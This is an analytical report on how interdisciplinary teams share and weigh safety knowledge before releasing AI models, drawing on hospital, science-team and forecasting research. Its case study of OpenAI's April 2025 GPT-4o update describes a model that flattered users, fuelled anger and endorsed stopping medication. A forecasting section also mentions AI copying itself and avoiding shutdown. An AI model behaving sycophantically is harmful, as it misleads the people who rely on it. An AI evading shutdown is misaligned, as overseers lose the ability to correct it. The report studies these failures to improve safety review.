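Nicholson and colleagues tested another method, similar to a premortem. They asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider how to prevent it. In a hiring task, groups that did this exchanged information better and made better decisions. A safety team could imagine a serious incident six months after release, which would give the lawyer a reason to mention a hazard that seemed too small to raise while everyone was talking about the launch.

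These results suggest a simple procedure for a release meeting. Before the meeting, each specialist writes down every reason for and against release, and the chair circulates a combined list showing who supplied each item. The team discusses the whole list before anyone states a preference. In the example, all ten reasons would be on one page, and nobody would need to remember them or find the right moment to speak. Specialists could also record their concerns before reading the product memo, although starting from the hazards alone might make the team too cautious.

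It is uncertain how well this would work at an AI developer. Most of the experiments used strangers who spent a few minutes on short lists of facts. Real specialists may work together for months and can check documents, which should make sharing easier. But their knowledge can be harder to explain than a fact such as a candidate's good grades. A microbiologist may need an hour to explain why one step in a protocol matters. A written list would at least show her colleagues that there is something to ask about.

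### The cost of coordinating specialists

Explaining takes time, and the amount needed can grow quickly with the size of the team. A team of n people contains

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. A team of four has 6 pairs and a team of twelve has 66, so the number of pairs grows elevenfold while the team only triples in size. If every pair needs half an hour a week to understand each other's work, each member spends 1.5 hours a week on these conversations in the small team and 5.5 hours in the large one.

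Few teams need every pair of members to talk. If one coordinator keeps in touch with everyone else, only 11 pairs in a team of 12 need to talk regularly. But the coordinator then has to understand each specialist well enough to pass on what matters, which is hard for an engineer who has never worked in a laboratory.

Specialists also use the same words differently. A statistician may call an estimate "biased" because it is wrong on average, while a lawyer may take the word to mean unlawful discrimination. Earlier research reviewed in *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people in different roles at AI companies interpret fairness differently and rely on different kinds of evidence, from metrics to personal experience. Two people can therefore agree that a model is "fair" and later discover that they meant different things.

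Research on scientific projects suggests that distance between institutions may contribute more to such costs than the mix of disciplines. A 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to its abstract, included in NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects with leaders from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced these problems only slightly.

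*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) then examined 491 projects. Those with more universities again did less to coordinate their work and produced fewer outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. In a statistical analysis, the lack of coordination accounted for the weaker results. Dividing up responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between researchers predicted success especially well. Projects were not randomly assigned to universities, so other differences between large and small collaborations could have contributed to the weaker results.

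A second institution can cause more trouble than a second discipline. In their later essay, Cummings and Kiesler describe a project in which researchers at one university needed equipment that belonged to a partner university, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented them from moving it. Two departments in the same building would have been much less likely to have that problem.

Having many disciplines can still be a disadvantage in a large group. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013) followed 549 research groups and compared their publications and citations before their projects started with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each added member contributed less when the group had more disciplines or more institutions. This is compatible with the 2005 result if a mix of fields is manageable in a small project but gets harder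 to manage as people join. The two studies also measured different things, since the 2005 study relied on outcomes that the projects reported.

Counting disciplines can also miss part of the loss of output. In Leahey's research, that loss was associated with the distance between fields, not their number. Computer science and statistics count as two disciplines, and so do computer science and virology, although the second pair is farther apart.

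For an AI developer, these findings support using a small core team with one person from each of the most important fields. They also suggest that coordinating outside experts will add costs beyond their fees. A microbiologist on staff can look at the model's logs the same day, whereas one at a university may first need a contract, a secure account and permission to see confidential results. Scientific projects last for years and are meant to produce publications, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a three-week safety test.

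Dividing work clearly can reduce the effort needed to coordinate. John Sulston, who led a major British centre in the Human Genome Project, recalled that "at first everyone did everything", as quoted by Cummings and Kiesler. The centre later recruited people with different skills and gave them different tasks. A red team could likewise make one person responsible for biological tests and another for the software around the model. But if the two never compare results, the team becomes multidisciplinary instead of interdisciplinary and may miss risks that depend on both the biology and the software.

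### Documents that several fields can use

A boundary object is a shared document or model that people from different fields can each use in their own way. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed the idea in 1989 in a study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley. A safety team could use a table of hazards this way. An engineer would read a row to learn which prompt causes a failure, a lawyer would read it to see who might be harmed, and both would know they were discussing the same failure. The table would reduce the work of coordination but not remove it, because someone has to keep it up to date and settle what its terms mean.

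AI LEGO is a web tool that turns a plan for an AI system into such an object. Before building it, Wu and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked on AI products. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should write the first plan, and five described problems that arose when that person handed it to designers or product managers. Three said the documents were too technical or too scattered for others to see how the developers had made their choices or where the risks might lie.

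With AI LEGO, the developer fills in linked blocks, one for each stage of the work, from defining the problem and collecting data to testing and feedback. Colleagues without technical training then review the blocks using a checklist. At the testing stage, for example, they check whether the performance measures are good enough to judge success. In the full version, they can also create personas, imaginary people whom the system might affect, and an AI model generates each persona's reaction to the plan.

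The researchers tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer in each team wrote three plans, one in each of the tool's two versions and one in Google Docs. The product manager and the designer then spent about 15 minutes on each plan looking for design choices that could cause harm. The Google Docs version included an established table for identifying harms, so teams had some guidance there too. The systems came from real AI incidents, with the names removed.

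| | Google Docs with harm table | Blocks and checklist | Blocks, checklist and AI personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful design choices found per reviewer | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Median likelihood of the harms (out of 4) | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

With the full version of AI LEGO, reviewers found about 195% more harmful design choices than with Google Docs. The structured plan and checklist alone produced an increase of about 95%, and the personas accounted for the rest. All the differences in number were statistically significant. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool reviewers had used to find them. They rated harms found with either version of AI LEGO as more likely to occur than those found with Google Docs, but found no significant difference in severity.

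Reviewers' comments suggest that the structure helped by making the plan easier to understand. Five of the twelve complained of unclear technical jargon with Google Docs, and none did with AI LEGO. One designer said that without the tool they would have had to ask the developer several questions, which matters if people hesitate to bother a busy colleague. But the blocks also gave reviewers a separate prompt for each stage, and people may write something in every empty box whether or not they understand the plan better.

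The increase is large for such a small study, but the counts come from only 12 reviewers, and the researchers did not fully control for how complex each system was. Two designers worried that the simulated personas lacked real-world knowledge or accuracy, and one said they could not judge whether the harms were real or how to prioritize them without further research.

The experiment also does not show whether the mix of roles helped, because every team had the same three roles and there was no group of three developers using the same tool for comparison. The product manager and the designer worked separately and never discussed their findings, and the developer did not revise the plan in response. The result is therefore evidence that a better document helps people from different jobs find more problems when they work alone. The experiment did not test whether they would share those problems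 in a meeting, or whether a developer keen to start building would accept them.

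## Whose warnings are heard

A specialist's warning can fail to affect a decision because she keeps it to herself or because her colleagues give it little weight. Both happen in hospitals. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) cites an analysis of malpractice cases in which nurses withheld information that physicians needed, and physicians ignored important information that nurses gave them.

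Specialists not speaking up and colleagues not listening to them need different remedies. If a microbiologist mentions a hazard half the time, and her colleagues take it seriously in 40% of those cases, her knowledge affects 20% of decisions. A workshop that got her to speak 80% of the time would raise that to 32%. Getting her colleagues to take her seriously 80% of the time instead would raise it to 40%. In practice the two problems are connected, since someone whose warnings have no effect has little reason to keep giving them.

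When people stay silent about a safety concern, there is no record of it, so researchers often have to ask them. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 who had worked in clinical settings, 88.3% had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third stayed silent in a risky situation.

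Rank can silence experienced people too. In 2003 the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha was worried about damage to the space shuttle Columbia, but did not speak up in a meeting with the mission's managers. He later told an interviewer that he was "too low down" and their leader was "way up here", according to the University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations*.

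### How groups decide who the expert is

People can't see expertise directly, so they infer it from cues such as a colleague's degree, job title or age. In *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, Bunderson (2003) studied how people do this in self-managed production teams at a large US technology company. He distinguished specific cues, which relate to the task (such as education and experience), from diffuse cues, which only indicate a social category (such as gender or ethnicity).

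Team members relied on both specific and diffuse cues to judge expertise. Specific cues better predicted whom a group saw as expert when its members had worked together longer and power was less centralised. Diffuse cues were better predictors in newer, more centralised groups. Groups also performed better when influence went to the members with relevant education and experience. This was a correlation within one company, and it may partly reflect successful groups finding it easier to recognise their experts.

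A red team that a developer assembles for three weeks under one manager has the features that were associated with reliance on diffuse cues. Its members have little time to learn who is good at what. Even a valid cue can mislead when people apply it to the wrong question. A senior machine-learning researcher's title is good evidence that he understands how models learn, but colleagues may also defer to him on whether a laboratory protocol would work, which a junior biologist can judge better.

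Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), a summary of Bunderson's study, describes two ways a team member can gain influence. Colleagues may recognise the member's expertise, or the organisation may give the member a formal leadership role. A formal role could help a specialist whom the engineers underrate. For example, a microbiologist with the authority to require a biological test before release would not depend on the engineers' opinion of her. That authority would be worthwhile only if her judgement is good, and whether recognised experts are more accurate is a separate question.

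### The case for and against hierarchy

When specialists disagree, someone has to decide. A team without a clear leader may still be arguing at its deadline, and two members may each assume that the other is handling an urgent fault. Theories that favour hierarchy predict that clear ranks prevent both problems by settling who does what and who defers to whom.

More hierarchical teams perform slightly worse on average. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams and estimated a correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and performance. That corresponds to about 46 in 100 of the more hierarchical teams succeeding, compared with 54 in 100 of the less hierarchical ones. Hierarchy also had a correlation of −0.11 with viability, a team's capacity to keep working together. Conditions that make conflict more likely accounted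 for the negative link. The researchers found no support for the predictions that hierarchy improves performance through better coordination or that it helps more on complex or interdependent tasks.

Two of their more detailed findings suggest opposite conclusions about hierarchy in AI safety teams. Hierarchy had a more negative link with performance in teams whose members had different skills, as interdisciplinary teams do. But the link was more positive when the task was ambiguous, and deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release is highly ambiguous. The researchers had also reported that hierarchy did more harm in teams with unstable membership, but withdrew that finding after correcting a coding error.

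Outside pressure may make matters worse. In a Stanford article by Walsh (2017), Greer describes research in which people in hierarchical teams turned on one another when facing an outside threat. The research was not about AI companies, but a rival's imminent launch could have the same effect on a developer's staff.

This doesn't mean a safety team should decide everything by consensus. An average of −0.08 is compatible with many hierarchical teams working well, and it doesn't separate the right to make the final decision from the right to be heard before it. A developer could give one executive the decision but have the most junior specialists present their evidence first. That seems sensible, but the averages can't show whether it works.

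### Rank and leadership in intensive care

Nembhard and Edmondson tested whether leaders can reduce the effect of rank. They surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada, where physicians, nurses and respiratory therapists treat the same newborns. The 1,440 respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues". The answers measured psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it.

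Physicians felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists. Judging from the published statistics, physicians scored roughly half a point higher than the other two groups on a seven-point scale. The average score was 5.3, so most staff felt fairly safe. The gap between the professions was much smaller in some units than in others.

The gap was smaller where nurses and therapists described the physicians in charge as inclusive, meaning that they asked for other professions' views and valued them. Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. Staff in units with more psychological safety were also more eager to join projects to improve care. The ratio of staff to beds, a measure of workload, did not significantly predict this eagerness.

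These links are strong, but as in other team surveys, contented staff may have answered every question favourably. Only 46% of the staff contacted replied, and people who felt unsafe may have been among those who didn't. The researchers also did not measure how often people spoke up or whether babies did better. According to the University of Washington's account of Edmondson's research, patient outcomes were better in units where psychological safety was higher or more equal, but the 2006 paper has no data on this.

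Two simulation experiments tested leaders' behaviour more directly. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes a trial with 55 medical students, who had practised burning tissue before cutting it. Each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students with phrases such as "Your opinion is important" and told the others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning first. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

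The gap is very large, but the trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the encouragement may have helped, the discouragement may have done harm, or both. The students could also appeal to a clear rule, because they had just learned that burning came first. A specialist who suspects a new kind of failure in an AI system seldom has such a rule.

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test with resident doctors in a simulated airway emergency. A senior anaesthetist made incorrect decisions while following either an inclusive or a hierarchical script, and the residents' likelihood of speaking up did not differ significantly between the two. A friendlier tone from the person in charge may therefore help in some situations and do little in others. It takes almost no effort to try, and there is no good argument for telling a red team to hold its questions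 for later.

### Teaching people to speak up

*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in which a 50-minute workshop made no significant difference to how anaesthetists responded to any of three problems in a simulated operation. The problems came from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop was given to 35 practising anaesthetists before the simulation and to 36 others afterwards. Such training should help if people stay silent because they don't know how to challenge a colleague.

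Uncertainty about the issue itself was among the hurdles participants mentioned most often. They also mentioned respect for the other person's experience, fear of repercussions and familiarity with the person. Courage and good phrasing don't resolve uncertainty, but participants found it easier to speak up when they could get a second opinion. This suggests that a tester who is unsure needs a colleague to check the evidence with as much as she needs encouragement.

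*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) examined 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare and found mixed results. In one, videos of senior doctors improved interns' attitudes towards challenging their seniors but not their behaviour in an exercise. Another trial found that after training, teams shared more information and were more assertive in a simulated resuscitation. Only three of the 14 studies measured psychological safety as an outcome, and few used any objective measures.

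*Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* summarises a later Swiss trial that compared simulation training with videos for operating-room staff. Neither significantly improved psychological safety, although the simulation group liked its training more and reported greater willingness to speak up. An AI developer that judged such a course by its feedback forms could easily conclude that it had improved psychological safety.

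Most of this training was for the people who should speak up. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that training leaders to invite comments and show appreciation for them is just as important. They cite a programme that gave intensive care leaders 23.5 hours of communication training, after which staff thought better of their leadership. The programme measured opinions rather than errors caught, so it is unclear whether leaders acted on more of the warnings they received.

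### What surgical checklists achieved

A checklist instead makes certain questions a routine part of the job. The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2009, partly to improve communication in the operating room. When a checklist requires the team to confirm that the sponge count is complete, a nurse who reports a missing sponge is answering a question rather than challenging a surgeon.

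| Study of the WHO checklist | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|
| First WHO study, 2009 | 11% | 7% |
| Two Norwegian hospitals, 2015 | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario, 2014 | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The three studies defined and recorded complications differently, so only the changes are worth comparing. In the early results, which Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* compares with Ontario's, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared hospitals before and after they adopted checklists under a provincial policy and found that no surgical outcome had improved.

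Chance is unlikely to explain Ontario's result. NEJM Journal Watch reports a death rate there of 0.71% before the checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. If the checklist had cut deaths by the same proportion as in the first study, the second period would have had over 300 fewer deaths, a difference the researchers would almost certainly have detected.

The Norwegian study has the best design of the three. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using the checklist at different times in a random order, so those still waiting serve as a comparison. A 2020 paper by the same team reported that complications fell furthest, to 11.5%, where staff followed the checklist most faithfully. But González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, found that three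 syntheses of checklist research, all favourable, merited "critically low" confidence, partly because they relied mostly on observational studies.

A checklist may work when people stop and answer the questions, but do little when they tick the boxes because the government requires it. A release form with a line for each specialist's signature could become a formality in the same way. Checklists also remind teams of practical tasks, so even the Norwegian result does not show how much of the benefit came from people speaking up.

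### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some kinds of evidence can also have more status than others. A chart from a test with thousands of users looks more scientific than a colleague's impression, and it is easier to defend if the decision goes wrong. If someone's knowledge comes from talking to patients, or from long conversations with a model, a team may trust the numbers over her judgment even if everyone respects her. OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case in which impressions and numbers conflicted.

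OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company developed and checked the update, which combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

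Before release, OpenAI ran automated "offline" tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with reactions to the old one.

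The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, had indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to release the update based on the offline and A/B results rather than withhold it because of the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, and about 500 million people were using the service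 each week.

### Whether OpenAI ignored its experts

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated and A/B tests override the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, calling the launch "the wrong call" and saying it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But the testers did raise concerns, and the company says it considered them before deciding. OpenAI heard the warnings and discounted them, and it is less obvious that this was unreasonable at the time.

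The testers' warning was vague. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on checks, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. Without that history, nobody can tell how much weight their unease deserved.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers say an update "feels off" for 60% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. After such a warning, the chance of a serious fault rises from 10% to about 18%. Suppose testers also make a specific complaint, such as "it agrees with everything I tell it", about 40% of faulty updates and only 2% of sound ones. After that warning, the chance is about 69%. An executive could reasonably launch after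 the vague warning, but launching after the specific one would be reckless.

The A/B tests deserved less weight than they received, though. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can score well. If users liked 90% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones, their approval would lower the chance of a fault only from 18% to about 16%. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it, so the test was likely to favour the fault that training had encouraged.

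OpenAI also had more relevant knowledge than the testers' remarks suggest. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the checks before release. Someone doing that research might have recognised what the testers were struggling to name. OpenAI does not say whether the researchers and testers talked.

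A vague warning was a good reason to find out more before launching. The company could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, shown these to the researchers and run a quick test for sycophancy. OpenAI's account presents a choice between launching and withholding, and does not mention a short delay to investigate.

The case is weaker evidence about interdisciplinary teams. OpenAI describes the testers as model designers and does not mention any psychologists or clinicians. A psychiatrist might have recognised the danger of a chatbot that agrees with a delusional user, but might equally have shared the testers' vague unease. The case does show that decision-makers can set aside the concerns of insiders with relevant experience when the numbers are favourable, so including outside specialists in the meeting would not be enough to prevent their evidence from being set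 aside too.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes on 2 May 2025:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It was adding tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline and A/B tests.
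- It planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The announcement includes no measurements of whether these changes work. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update.

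The sycophancy test would be the easiest to evaluate. OpenAI could run it on the withdrawn version and on earlier ones to see whether it distinguishes them. The test would catch a repeat of the April problem, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

The power to block a launch on qualitative evidence is more ambitious, and its value depends on how the company uses it. In the invented example, testers would feel uneasy about 33 of every 100 updates, 6 of them faulty and 27 sound. Blocking all 33 would stop many sound updates, and executives might soon start to disregard the testers again. Holding each one for a day or two while somebody investigates would be much less disruptive. Hospital research offers little guidance on this, because its trials mostly measured whether people spoke up rather than whether those in charge responded well.

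An alpha phase would bring in more people, but volunteers who enjoy flattery could repeat the error of the A/B tests. The phase would be more useful if OpenAI asked them whether the model had ever agreed with them when it shouldn't have, rather than whether they liked it.

A developer could also start keeping a record of each tester's warnings, which OpenAI's account lacks. Before each launch, every tester would write down what seemed wrong, what harm it might cause and how likely that harm was. After a year of updates, the company would know whose concerns tended to precede real problems and whose it could safely discount.

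## How judgements from different fields are combined

Specialists who have shared what they know may still disagree about how likely a harm is. The simplest way to get one figure from several is to average them, and some short algebra shows when this works. If n people give estimates x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, and the true value is t, then

(x̄ − t)² = Σ(xᵢ − t)² / n − Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n.

The squared error of the mean estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Each person's error is the sum of their estimate's difference from the mean (xᵢ − x̄) and the mean's difference from the truth (x̄ − t). Squaring and averaging these errors gives the variance plus the squared error of the mean. The cross terms disappear because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

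Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations about medicines, and two teams of three people try to estimate that figure.

| | Team with opposite errors | Team with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 2, 6, 25 | 20, 25, 30 |
| Mean (%) | 11 | 25 |
| Average squared error | 101.67 | 241.67 |
| Spread | 100.67 | 16.67 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1 | 225 |

In the first team, two people guess too low and one guesses too high, so their errors nearly cancel when averaged. In the second, everyone guesses too high, so the mean is 15 points too high.

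The spread is never negative, so the mean's squared error can't be larger than the members' average squared error. But the mean can easily be less accurate than the best member, as in the second team, where the person who said 20% was closer than the team's mean.

Diversity of opinion helps only if the errors point in different directions. If the second team adds a member from another field who estimates 4%, the squared error of the mean falls from 225 to about 95. If she instead estimates 60%, the estimates spread out far more, but the squared error rises to about 564. The new member is useful when she corrects her colleagues' bias, and a manager can't tell whether she does from the size of the disagreement.

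The identity also applies to Brier scores, where t is the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score of several people's average probability is therefore never worse than the average of their individual scores.

### Discussion, anonymous rounds and second estimates

Team members can also exchange views before anyone averages their ratings. In an open discussion, they argue until they settle on one answer. In the Delphi method, they write down their ratings and reasons separately, read everyone else's without names attached, and may then change their own, usually over two or three rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) starts with private estimates. Members then see everyone's estimates, discuss the differences and make a second private estimate, and someone averages the results.

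Open discussion lets a lawyer ask a microbiologist what she means, but it also lets early preferences and rank sway the group. Anonymous written rounds reduce the influence of rank, since nobody knows which comment came from the chief scientist. However, participants can't ask the writer of a comment follow-up questions, which matters when they come from different fields. Members can instead give estimates, discuss them, then revise them in private, so a junior member can still disagree with her boss. The boss may dominate the discussion, so this method usually relies on a facilitator.

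In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) used this third approach in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health, and ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. In each workshop, participants answered five to ten factual questions from the workshop's own area, to which the researchers knew the answers. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value.

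In all six workshops, the average accuracy of the best guesses improved substantially after discussion. Participants spent part of the discussion agreeing on what the words in a question meant, and a mixed team at an AI developer would probably need to do this even more.

The study provides weaker evidence about which part of the procedure helped. No group answered twice without seeing other people's estimates, so some of the gain might have come from simply answering a second time. In two workshops, half the participants saw the other estimates but did not discuss them, and the paper does not report their improvement separately. The researchers also did not compare the procedure with a Delphi panel or an ordinary meeting.

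### Whether status predicts accuracy

A team that knew in advance who would be most accurate could give that person's estimate more weight. Burgman and colleagues tested whether people can predict who that will be. Before answering the questions, participants briefly described their experience, then privately scored themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each to do.

Workshop participants' scores for their own expertise correlated strongly with their peers' scores for them, with correlations ranging from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops. Peers also tended to give higher scores to people with more years of experience.

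But those scores were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion, although the workshops were so small that a modest link could easily have gone undetected in each. The average correlation, giving more weight to larger workshops, is about 0.18, with more highly regarded participants tending to be more accurate. That would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so status may help a little in predicting accuracy, but far less than the participants expected.

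After discussion, the group average did about as well as, or better than, the most highly regarded person in each workshop. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the group, because it uses that person's answers from before the discussion.

Other studies have also found that credentials say little about accuracy:

- *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to their performance, although those who had published at least one report or paper judged their own uncertainty better.
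- In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, education, publications and experience did not predict who could tell whether a research finding would hold up when repeated. Skill with numbers was moderately related to accuracy. The more accurate participants were also more likely to admit that a claim lay outside their expertise.
- According to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers had slightly worse Brier scores for studies in their own area (0.61) than for other cancer studies (0.52), though the difference could be due to chance. They were more optimistic about their own area.

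Knowing a subject still seems to help. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts had smaller errors than non-experts on all four questions. But among people who know something about a subject, stronger credentials are a weak reason to prefer one person's estimate to another's.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them, for example on results that nobody has published yet. A developer could do this with little effort by asking its specialists to predict the results of each model evaluation before running it. Until it has a record of their accuracy, weighting the judgements of people with relevant knowledge equally is a reasonable default.

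### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked against known answers, and those made by people who study the subject differ by large factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a test of whether debate would bring such estimates closer together. The institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and offered participants money for persuading others. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years.

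| Median forecast by 2100, all causes | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

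The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled long waits for replies, hastily written notes, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to discuss the disagreements in depth on calls. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Delphi also uses anonymity and written exchange, so it may have the same problems.

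The groups differed in more than subject knowledge. According to a passage quoted in the same discussion, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the medians therefore doesn't measure how training in a field affects judgement.

The wording of a question can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction. In a related survey of the public, asking people for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage reportedly lowered their estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. Averaging their answers would not have removed any effect there was.

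### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. All the concerned participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

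The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about 5 points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate did not cause all of that change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

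In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered several explanations for the remaining gap. Misunderstanding was unlikely to explain it, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points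 to about 21.5.

The groups' longer-term expectations differed much more. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. But the groups gave similar chances of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The groups also had different assumptions about how to reason. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. An engineer and a historian on a safety team could disagree in a similar way, and exchanging facts might not help.

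People are not always this stubborn. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated. Most of those scholars could presumably test their question with an experiment, which nobody can do for a question about what will happen to humanity by 2100.

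Averaging helps little when two groups' estimates are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary mean is about 10%, which neither group would accept. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is about 1.5%. Both are standard ways to combine estimates, but the first gives a risk more than six times as large as the second. The result depends so heavily on the choice of formula that someone who reads only the combined figure learns little about the experts' views.

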